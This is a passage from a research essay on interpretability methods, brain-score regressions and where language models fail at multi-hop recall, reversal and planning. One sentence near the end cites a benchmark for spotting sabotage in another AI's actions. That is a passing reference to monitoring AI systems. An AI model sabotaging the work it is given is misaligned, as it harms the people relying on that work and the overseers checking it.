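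The interventions that test a graph are also not fully independent of it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress a group of features, they hold the activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Researchers using the method have also typically tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. The drop in the Texas features when the Dallas features are suppressed is therefore weaker evidence than the change in Claude's answer. Lindsey and colleagues themselves rely most on changes in output.

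The choice of examples probably also makes models look more like people. The method worked well on only about a quarter of prompts, and the researchers call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". Readers easily recognise the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin because a person would explain the answer that way. If the model had combined hundreds of weak influences that nobody could name, the prompt would have been among the three-quarters on which the method didn't work well. So the published graphs can't be used to estimate how often models reason in recognisable steps. The larger experiments on two-hop recall are better evidence of that, because researchers chose those questions before seeing whether the mechanism was readable.

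### Right answers from a dormant pathway

An intervention can change an answer in exactly the expected way without touching the mechanism that normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that only copies its input, x. It has three hidden units:

H₁ = x, H₂ = 0, H₃ = x

output = 0·H₁ + 2·H₂ + 1·H₃ = x

Only H₃ carries the input through to the output. H₁ also carries the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. H₂ could affect the output, but it is always zero, which makes it a dormant pathway.

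Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and wants it to behave as if the input were 5. The researcher takes a single direction, which weights H₁ and H₂ equally and leaves out H₃, and replaces the activity along it with the activity from a run on 5. H₁ is 4 higher in that run and H₂ is the same, so the replacement adds the average difference, 2, to each.

| Run | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
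| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction replaced | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is 5 because H₁ supplied the information and H₂ influenced the result. The two never work together in a normal run, so the researcher has not found where the network keeps its input, although the output makes it look that way.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, using sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until replacing it changes the output as desired. In an MLP layer that contributes little to this task, replacing the learned direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. They also found a direction elsewhere in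 the model that did hold up, and they don't conclude that such interventions are useless.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that these effects are facts about the geometry of representations, and that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test keeps only the part of a direction that the output depends on and checks whether the effect survives. When Wu and colleagues apply it to H₃ alone, which everyone agrees is the right answer, the output falls from 5 to 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so it does better than the right one. Rescaling what remains of each direction to full length doesn't help, because both then give 5. In this network at least, the test can't identify the illusion.

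Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Interventions in its MLP layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They would interpret that low success rate as a failure to find anything. This is a fair criticism of the GPT-2 result, but the copying network still shows that a perfect result can be misleading.

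A simpler check is to replace the whole state as well. If the researcher replaces all of H₁ and H₂ with their values from the other run, H₁ becomes 5, H₂ stays at 0, and the output is still 1. One direction has achieved what the two units together cannot. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up:

effect of one part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole

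A part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, as in the example, where 4 + (−4) = 0. A method that rewards large effects will favor such parts. In a small model reading film reviews, replacing one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They found this across fourteen models.

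Some of the experiments on recall and planning, including back-patching and the comparison of rhymes at the line break, avoid this problem because they replaced all the activity at a token. The Texas swap, the steering of rhymes and the swaps in the J-space are more exposed to it because they use selected directions. Still, none of them trained a direction to produce the answer it was meant to explain. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" gives "6", but nobody had optimised the "ant" vector to produce that answer. An easy further check would be to copy in the model's whole state from a prompt about ants and see whether the J-space swap ever has a larger effect than copying the whole state.

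### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge a feature by how easily they can describe the texts that activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this measure reveals anything about what a model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity using a few active features out of a large set.

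A separate language model wrote a description of each feature. It was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. In many settings, particularly with the larger Pythia models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

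That last result suggests that random networks do so well because their features get their structure from the text. If the word "Texas" always enters the network as the same vector, it produces much the same activity each time, and a feature for that activity is easy to describe.

But Heap and colleagues did find a difference on another measure. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represent something more abstract than a word. In random models, features responded to only one or a few words, even in later layers. Average interpretability scores don't reflect this difference. The similarity in those scores may also not extend beyond language, because earlier research on networks that process chess games found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

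This objection mostly does not apply to the Dallas circuit. Its Texas features were active although the prompt never mentions Texas, and changing them changed the answer. A random network could not have given that answer. The objection applies more to the comparison between a Golden Gate Bridge feature and a neuron for the Sydney Opera House if the only evidence is that each responds selectively, because a feature in a random network could also respond to a landmark's name. The comparison would be more convincing if the feature also responded to descriptions that leave out the name.

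### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a correct description may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this. For instance:

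XOR = (A or B) and not (A and B)

XOR = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers removed parts of the network in every combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They could label the neurons in each circuit with logical steps in an average of 536 consistent ways. They also started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different placements.

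The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Passing the intervention test shows only that a network behaves like the proposed algorithm under the interventions tried, and another algorithm might pass too. For example, we can't tell from the Texas swap whether the model looks up the state's capital in one operation or adds a cue for Texas to a cue for capitals. More specific interventions could distinguish between these, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends them when several pathways can each produce a behaviour.

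One reply is that toy networks are a poor guide to language models, which must use the same weights for a vast number of tasks. The effect of adding tasks partly supports this, though the benefit was no longer clear beyond four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

Wu and colleagues defend distributed alignment search partly by arguing that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. That may be enough for engineering, but it helps less when comparing a model with the brain. If two different algorithms both fit a model, the model will appear to match a brain that uses either of them.

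### How a regression becomes a brain score

A brain score measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. People read or listen to a text, and the model receives the same text. For each word or sentence, the model supplies a vector x, and each recording site supplies a number y. Researchers then look for weights w that predict one from the other:

predicted y = w·x + b

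The vectors from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, contain 1,600 numbers, and an experiment may have only a few hundred sentences. With so many weights, a regression could fit almost any recording. Researchers therefore penalise large weights (ridge regression) and score the predictions on data that they left out of the fitting. A common score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the training average)

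A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

The result depends on which data the researchers hold out for testing. The fMRI signal drifts slowly, so scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Suppose someone reads three passages of four sentences each, and the activity at one site rises gradually throughout. The researchers hold out one sentence at random from each passage. Their "model" contains no information about language, only a label for the passage each sentence belongs to, so the regression predicts that the activity for a held-out sentence will be the average for the other three sentences in its passage.

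| Passage | Activity for the three training sentences | Prediction | Activity for the held-out sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Violins | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Beekeeping | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 11 |

Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 3. Guessing the training average of 6 every time gives squared errors of 9 + 1 + 25 = 35. The score is therefore 1 − 3/35 = 0.91, although the labels contain nothing about volcanoes, violins or bees.

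If the researchers hold out the whole beekeeping passage, the training data doesn't include its label, so the regression can only predict the training average and the score drops to 0. A language model's vectors can also serve as passage labels, because sentences in the same passage share a topic and a context. If the researchers shuffle the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, the language model's score will include the drift.

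### What GPT-2 XL predicts

In an influential 2021 comparison, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 models could predict three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and on one set it accounted for all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Many took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, is optimised to predict the next word. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer design is brain-like even without training.

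Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They refined the passage labels so that nearby sentences in a passage have similar labels and sentences from different passages have unrelated ones. On shuffled fMRI data from people reading short passages, these labels outperformed GPT-2 XL. They also accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

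When the researchers held out whole passages, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers almost reversed, and the middle layers went from predicting brain activity worst to predicting it best. Which layer appears to match the brain can therefore depend on how researchers divide their data.

Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of what the untrained network explained. The researchers represented each sentence by the sum of the network's vectors for its words. A step in the network's first layer gives these vectors a positive average even when the weights are random, so longer sentences have larger sums. The network also receives a vector for each word's position in the text.

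Sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors (which ignore context) accounted for 81% and 90% of the trained network's fit to the brain data in the two experiments. Adding the sense of each word and the structure of the sentence raised this to 90% and 98%. On recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, word position alone accounted for 82%. On the third dataset, from people listening to stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance once the researchers stopped shuffling the data.

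So these scores provide little evidence about how either system processes a sentence, and even less about how it combines two facts. Fixed word vectors still capture meaning, so words that are similar in GPT-2 do seem to produce similar brain activity in people. Feghhi and colleagues note that their datasets were small, and that context might contribute more with many hours of recordings from each person.

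In 2025, Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to more models, methods and recordings. They again found that shuffling had produced unreliable results, and that simple signals such as word position and word rate rivalled trained models. The way researchers extract a model's activity could also favour one family of models over another.

Defenders of brain scores can cite a harder test. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the 2021 comparison, reported using GPT-2 XL to choose new sentences that should strongly raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the intended effects in people whose recordings had not been used to fit the regression. Drift within a passage can't explain this result. But unusual sentences might raise activity for many reasons, so controlling how strongly an area responds falls far short of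 showing that the area uses GPT-2's algorithm.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) partly supports both sides. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French, so the match isn't specific to one dataset. But neither how surprising each word was nor how much each layer compressed information reproduced the pattern of prediction scores across layers. This counts against the idea that models match the brain because both predict the next word.

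### Brain activity before a heard word

Brain activity before a word begins seemed to provide more direct evidence for prediction. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues reported that when patients with implanted electrodes listened to a podcast, the vector for an upcoming word predicted their brain activity several hundred milliseconds before they heard it. When listeners were likely to expect a different word, this earlier activity matched the expected word better than the actual one. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that people, like language models, continually predict the next word.

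In 2023, Charlotte Caucheteux, Alexandre Gramfort and Jean-Rémi King analyzed fMRI from 304 people who listened to stories. They reported that adding information about later words to a language model's vectors improved its brain score, and that the improvement was largest for words about eight positions ahead.

The difficulty is that neighbouring words are related. Someone who has just heard "peanut" has brain activity for "peanut", and "butter" often comes next. A regression can learn that this activity goes with the vector for "butter" even if the listener has predicted nothing. As a rough illustration, suppose that brain activity has a correlation of 0.5 with some property of the current word, and that this property has a correlation of 0.4 with the same property of the next word. If activity depends only on the current word, its correlation with the next word will be

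0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

This would account for 4% of the variation, about as much as GPT-2 XL's whole score on the reading data (3–4%) when Feghhi and colleagues held out full passages.

Inés Schönmann and colleagues tested this alternative in 2025 by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech or with vectors for the words already heard, neither of which can predict anything. The same analysis still produced the supposed signs of prediction, including the stronger effect for predictable words. Corrections that researchers had proposed did not reliably remove the problem. The match with expected words has the same weakness, because a word that listeners expect is usually one that fits closely with what they have just heard.

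Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth question the broader argument because they found that a language model's representations can predict brain activity well without being the best ones for predicting the next word. They think training on prediction teaches a model many general properties of language, and that the regression uses those properties. A model trained to translate might predict brain activity for the same reason.

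People may still predict upcoming words. The N400 at least shows that context prepares them for some words more than others. But brain activity before a heard word is evidence that the listener has represented that word in advance only if the activity exceeds what the earlier words and sounds explain. Recordings of speakers and typists have a similar problem, although speakers do have to prepare a word before they say it.

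### How MEG can miss or invent replay

Studies of human replay face a different problem, because they look for very brief events in very noisy signals. The usual MEG method, temporally delayed linear modelling, has three stages. Researchers first show people each picture many times and train a classifier to recognise the brain activity it evokes. They then apply the classifiers to a later period, when people are resting or making a choice, to get a running estimate pᵢ(t) of how strongly picture i is active at time t. Finally, they ask whether activity for one picture predicts activity for another a short time later:

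pⱼ(t + Δ) = Σᵢ βᵢⱼ(Δ) pᵢ(t) + error

If people learned the order A, B, C, forward replay at a delay of Δ should make β large from A to B and from B to C. Researchers subtract the β values for the reverse order and repeat the calculation for many delays, perhaps every 10 milliseconds up to 600.

With 60 delays and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, if the delays were independent. Researchers therefore scramble the order of the pictures many times and record the largest value at any delay each time. The value for the real order has to exceed nearly all of these.

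Brain rhythms can also look like a sequence. Many people at rest have a strong rhythm of around 10 cycles a second. If the classifiers for A and B both pick it up, but a quarter of a cycle apart, B will repeatedly seem to follow A by 25 milliseconds. Researchers can add terms for the rhythm to the regression, but these may also remove some genuine replay that happens at the same rate.

The method can also miss replay. A classifier trained while people look at a picture may work poorly when they only recall it, and a single error breaks a sequence. Simon Kern and colleagues found no replay in people resting after they had learned a network of linked pictures. To interpret this result, they inserted artificial replay into recordings of the same people resting before the task. Their analysis detected it reliably only when they added more than one sequence per second, which is probably far more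 than the brain produces. When they varied the amount of artificial replay according to each participant's performance, the analysis did not recover a strong correlation between the two.

A failure to find replay with MEG is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Positive results, such as the stronger replay that Wimmer and colleagues found when planning was more useful, are harder to dismiss, since people might replay more often just before a choice than at rest. But we could test how far to trust these positive results by using Kern's method, which adds a known signal and checks whether the analysis finds it.

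### Controls for a claimed match

Exploratory work can go ahead without most of these precautions, because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. A claim that a model and the brain do something in the same way should pass five controls:

1. Researchers should repeat the analysis on networks with the same design and random weights. This need not be expensive. If a trained network beats all of 20 random ones, the result is already significant at the usual 5% level, since the chance of its coming first among 21 by luck is 1/21. For brain recordings, rest before learning or the sound of the speech can serve a similar purpose.

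2. They should compare the match with what a rival algorithm would produce. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. Serre and Pavlick describe a similar problem with Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It could sometimes predict them without information about the task, by using patterns in the person's earlier choices.

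3. They should test on separate stretches of data, such as whole passages or stories, and preferably on new people. Holding out scattered words or sentences lets drift and context leak from the training data into the test.

4. They should change the proposed intermediate and check that the answer changes to match. In a model, they should also replace the whole state, to see whether the selected part has an effect that the whole does not. In people, they will mostly have to change what the person sees or hears, which is a weaker test.

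5. They should report the failures, including how many prompts gave no readable circuit, how many layers or delays they searched, and how often an intervention changed nothing.

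## What does the comparison predict about model failures?

If models and people recall and plan in similar ways, knowing about people should help predict where models fail. But we can predict some failures from the circuit alone. For example, a model that looks up one fact and then another in a fixed stack of layers should have trouble with long chains. The human comparison adds something only if it predicts a failure that we couldn't predict from the circuit, or if it is right where the two predictions disagree.

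### Two facts learned apart

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues measured the basic failure with what they called the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong out of those whose halves it can answer separately. Larger GPT-3 models knew more facts, but the gap stayed at about 40%, so they were no better at combining the facts they knew.

Models can use shortcuts to answer questions about real facts, so Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans used invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They wrote 693 chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on them. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of texts.) For 450 chains, the training texts also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models this kind of question.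 For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts. They could recall those facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate answer, but they did no better than chance when they didn't write it out.

The work of Biran and colleagues suggests that the failure may occur because the second fact is in a layer that has already run by the time the model finds Hay. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if training put facts in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only higher layers on the second facts, and the model still couldn't combine them.

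Models could combine invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and they had some success when only the first fact was invented. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created that language. It got about 20% of such questions right, compared with about 65% when the question directly named the real entity, such as Scala.

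Balesni and colleagues guessed that models fail because the intermediate entity has two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay". To find Hay's birthplace, it needs the internal representation it forms when it reads "Hay". *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides strong evidence for this guess.

Shi taught three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that, for instance, a person had become a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models got only 30% of such questions right. Shi then compared the model's activity at the phrase for that person's country with the original model's activity when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence:

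distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the activity at the phrase, e is the activity at "Japan", and a distance of 0 would mean that they are identical. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, the typical distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 afterwards. The model had learned to answer "Japan", but its activity at the phrase was no closer to its activity at "Japan" than before.

Next, Shi added this distance to the error that training minimises. The distance fell to 0.16, and accuracy rose to 71% in Qwen2.5 and to 62% and 63% in the other two models, compared with the 51–54% they scored on the same chains with their original facts. When Shi instead pulled h towards the vector that makes a model output "Japan", accuracy was only 22–23%, so the form of the intermediate matters as well as its identity. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things, adding the distance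 to the training error raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%.

The scoring was generous because any answer containing the right name counted. Under a stricter rule, the new method scored 45–53%, still well above the 30–37% for the models' original facts. A more important limit is that the models already knew every intermediate, such as Japan. Shi's results don't cover intermediates like "Hay", which exists only in the fine-tuning texts, so a model has no established way of reading it.

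*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* comes closer, because everything in its main experiment is invented. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch and, like Kohli and colleagues, left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions. The model learned to use these facts as the first hop of a new question, but never as the second. When it answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into a word. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up the fact, which a second hop requires them to do.

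To test this explanation, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, which were presented as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially. Running the same layers twice also raised accuracy, to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and 84% when both were. A Llama-style model trained on real facts scored 74% and 62% in the same two cases.

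On this account, a newly learned fact should work better as the first hop than as the second. The Scala questions fit this prediction, since the new fact came first. Shi's data seem to contradict it, because ordinary fine-tuning gave 81–89% accuracy when the new fact came last. However, the model may have scored well there because it gave its new answer too readily and that answer happened to be right. Shi fine-tuned separately for each case, and afterwards Qwen2.5 got wrong 58% of the questions it had previously answered correctly about the same relation for other subjects.

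### Linking facts during learning and rest

People often link overlapping memories as they learn, a process called integrative encoding. Models do something similar when two facts appear in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a direct link can form because "Russ" is still in the context when training adjusts the prediction of "Showing". The model then doesn't need to chain the two facts when it answers.

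For facts in separate documents, the human analogy predicts more specifically that alternating between overlapping facts should help models combine them, because people showed signs of integration only when the overlapping pairs alternated. Balesni and colleagues mixed all their facts together during training, so the models also alternated between overlapping facts, but it didn't help. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" doesn't make a model retrieve Russ, because the model learned to go only from Russ to Hay.

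But people don't always need to link facts in advance. In the study by Barron and colleagues, volunteers learned the two halves of the chain on different days and seem to have used one retrieved memory as the cue for another. Shi's method in effect gives a model that ability, so the contrast between people and fine-tuned models may depend as much on the form in which they retrieve a fact as on when they link it to others.

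Another remedy, suggested by the links that mice formed at rest, is to let a model practise combining a new fact with others before it is tested. Shi tried two versions. In one, the model wrote its own multi-step questions about the new fact, answered them with the fact in view, and trained on the answers. This raised accuracy from 30% to 34–38%. In the other, a separate language model wrote the practice material, and accuracy was 27–34%. This remedy therefore raised accuracy by at most about eight points, while the remedy based on the circuit at least doubled it. Further practice might help more, since the model wrote only about five questions per fact.

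### Longer chains and background text

A model can use attention to retrieve a fact in the prompt at any layer, but it can retrieve a fact in its weights only at the layers that store it. Given this circuit, models should combine facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt. Most people would expect the same of a reader with the facts on the page, so this test can't distinguish a prediction based on the circuit from one based on human readers, but it can show how much easier the task becomes.

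*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, without letting them reason in writing. It used only chains for which the model knew every fact, and left out those with a direct link between entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. Three leading models (from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families) got every two-hop question right when the facts were in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains. From memory, they got 37–64% of two-hop questions right, and at most 12% once a chain had four hops. So the compositionality gap for these models is still 36–63% on two-hop questions, though the questions allow fewer shortcuts than those of 2022.

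Models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50–60 points as a list of connections. The same three models could name a neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. The two-step question doesn't specify a single path, and the model also has to rule out points it could reach in one step.

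Smaller models fail on much simpler material. In the birth-year task from *Physics of Language Models*, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters showed any sign of combining two statements, getting about 50% right where guessing would give 33%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers put 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements. In a simpler task with the same amount of background text, transformers could still recall a single birth year at least 99.5% of the time, so the text disrupted the combination but not the recall. Neither the circuit nor the human analogy clearly predicts this. A person reading a page of irrelevant text would be at least as likely to forget the years as to fail to combine them. However, these models were trained only on ordinary text prediction, and the far larger models in *ImplicitHop* coped well with their decoys.

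Models can look up facts in parallel, but a step that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. If depth is the bottleneck, adding a step in sequence should reduce accuracy more than adding a fact that can be looked up in parallel. Greenblatt's tests in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* support this. One question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao had predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts this way without writing out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Across a larger set of such sums, Gemini scored 89%. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it scored 36%, although the added step requires only one more familiar fact.

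Newer models have raised this limit. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 63% of questions right on a test of chained lookups, and GPT-6 Astra got 100%, with chains of up to ten steps. The test suite classifies this task as abstract reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about recall from memory. But in informal tests on newly written questions, Astra often chained four or five facts from memory, which GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did. Astra is a looped transformer, and results from the small looped models described earlier would predict such a gain. But Astra probably differs from its predecessors in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop.

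The human analogy predicts the effect of pauses better than a simple account based on the number of layers. People usually do better with more time to think, and meaningless tokens before the answer also help models, as Greenblatt found with the numbers from 1 to 300. The layer account gives no reason why they should. *Reading Between the Dots* shows that two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute something at these tokens. When the researchers transplanted the stored activity at the tokens from one question to another, the answers switched too. In Astra, 500 such tokens raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The analogy is loose, however, because extra tokens don't add steps in sequence.

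### From A to B and back

GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it usually failed when asked to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported this in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. The problem concerns facts stored in the weights, since models can easily reverse a statement in their prompt.

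The name "reversal curse" is slightly misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names doesn't always produce a valid question. For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't imply that an actor is Tom Cruise. A fair test needs the inverse of the relation, which for Tom Cruise and his mother means replacing "mother" with "son".

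The circuit makes the failure unsurprising. Training on the mother's name strengthens whatever leads from Cruise to Pfeiffer, and nothing in that process requires a path back. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. If the model trains only on forward facts, then for a reversed question

score(right answer) − score(any other answer) = 0

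The weights that would lead from B to A stay at zero, so the model has no preference among the candidates.

The model might instead fail because it hasn't learned that "son" can be the inverse of "mother". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this with controlled sets of facts and found that the order of the text caused the failure. When the training data presented facts in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

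Human memory for pairs would have suggested the opposite result. In 1962, Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that associations are symmetrical, and in 2002 Michael Kahana found that people who could recall one word of a pair from the other could usually do the reverse. Pattern completion would suggest the same, since any part of an event can bring back the rest.

People are much less flexible with sequences than with pairs. Most can name the letter after Q more quickly than the letter before it, and few can recite a song backwards. Since a language model learns from text in one direction, reciting may be a better comparison than learning pairs. That is easy to see once the result is known, but someone predicting it in advance could have chosen either kind of human memory, and the two lead to opposite predictions.

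### Choosing the first step too early

In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan devised a small planning task that ordinary training fails to teach. A star graph has a centre with several arms, each a chain of points. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the centre and the point at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Here is a tiny example with two arms:

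connections: M–P, S–K, S–M, K–T

path from S to P: S, M, P

Only the choice of M is difficult, because the model has to trace the arm from P back to the centre, which takes more steps the longer the arm is. After M, it can look for the connection that leads onward.

During training, the model is always given the correct path so far, even when it would have chosen another arm. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that the model therefore quickly learns to predict every later point from the one before it, and these easy predictions use up nearly all of the training signal. Only one point per path is left to teach the model to trace an arm backwards, which isn't enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan called the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. When the trained model has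 to write a path by itself, it picks an arm at random, so with five arms it is right about 20% of the time.

Similar networks succeed when researchers change the training, so this failure doesn't come from a lack of layers. The best-known remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that this works on a star graph with two arms, where next-token training fails. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on a larger graph, with five arms and a path length of five, but a model trained to predict the order of later tokens solved the task perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained to predict their own next internal state reached close to 100% accuracy on every star graph tested.

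*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the training method but changes the training text, inserting a later point on the path before the path begins. This resembles how a person would approach a maze, by looking at the goal before choosing a turn. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also found that the task became easy when models wrote the path backwards from the goal. But researchers predicted the failure by studying what the training rewards, with little help from the human analogy.

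*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) notes that star graphs are an extreme case, and most text contains some clue to what comes next. Still, the same reasoning may help explain why backward planning in couplets is weak.

### A scorecard

| Prediction | Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing two facts in the right order of layers lets a model combine them | Circuit | Train separate groups of layers on invented facts | Wrong |
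| Giving the intermediate the form it has when read lets a model combine facts | Circuit | Add the distance to the training error | Right for familiar intermediates |
| Alternating overlapping facts links them | People | Mix separate facts during fine-tuning | Wrong |
| Practising combinations links facts | People | Train on self-written questions | A few points' gain |
| A further step costs more than a further fact | Circuit | Compare sums with naming an element | Right |
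| A pause before the answer helps | People | Add meaningless tokens | Right for strong models |
| A fact learned in one direction works in the other | People (pairs) | Reverse the question | Wrong |
| Easy later steps prevent a model from learning the first | Training | Star graphs | Right |
| Damage to the J-space harms two-hop recall but spares fluent writing | People | Remove J-space activity | Right |

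The J-space result is the best evidence that research on the human brain can help predict model failures. Global workspace theory separates flexible reasoning from routine processing, which gave researchers a reason to test many tasks that a diagram of the Dallas circuit would not have suggested. The theory was less successful at predicting which tasks the model would do worse on.

The scorecard probably overstates how well each source predicts failures, because researchers already knew many of the results when they looked for explanations. The reversal curse shows how much freedom this gives them in choosing an explanation. A stricter comparison would have one group write down predictions from the circuit and another write down predictions from human experiments, before anyone tests a new model, and then count which group was right more often.

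### Errors that people and models don't share

In 25–56% of their wrong answers to questions like the one about Japan, Shi's conventionally fine-tuned models gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Japan" instead of the name of its head of state. A person who didn't know the answer might name the wrong politician, but would be very unlikely to name the country.

The analogy also predicts errors that models don't make. A person who heard the birth years of five strangers and then read several pages about something else would probably forget most of the years. In *Physics of Language Models*, transformers with 8 billion parameters recalled the right year more than 97% of the time after 2,000 tokens of unrelated text. We also shouldn't expect a model to swap sounds, as in "lork yibrary", because it has no separate stage for arranging the sounds of words it has already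 chosen.

Even the time a problem takes people is an unreliable guide to whether a model will fail. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) measured how long people need for questions that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 the time was about three minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. A rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 15–40 minutes.

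The times behind these averages vary enormously between tasks. For Astra, the time was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, and about 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in another AI's actions. A language model estimated some of the human times, but errors in those estimates are unlikely to account for a 600-fold difference. Human thinking time predicted the length of models' written reasoning quite well, but it is a much poorer guide to what a model can do before it writes anything.
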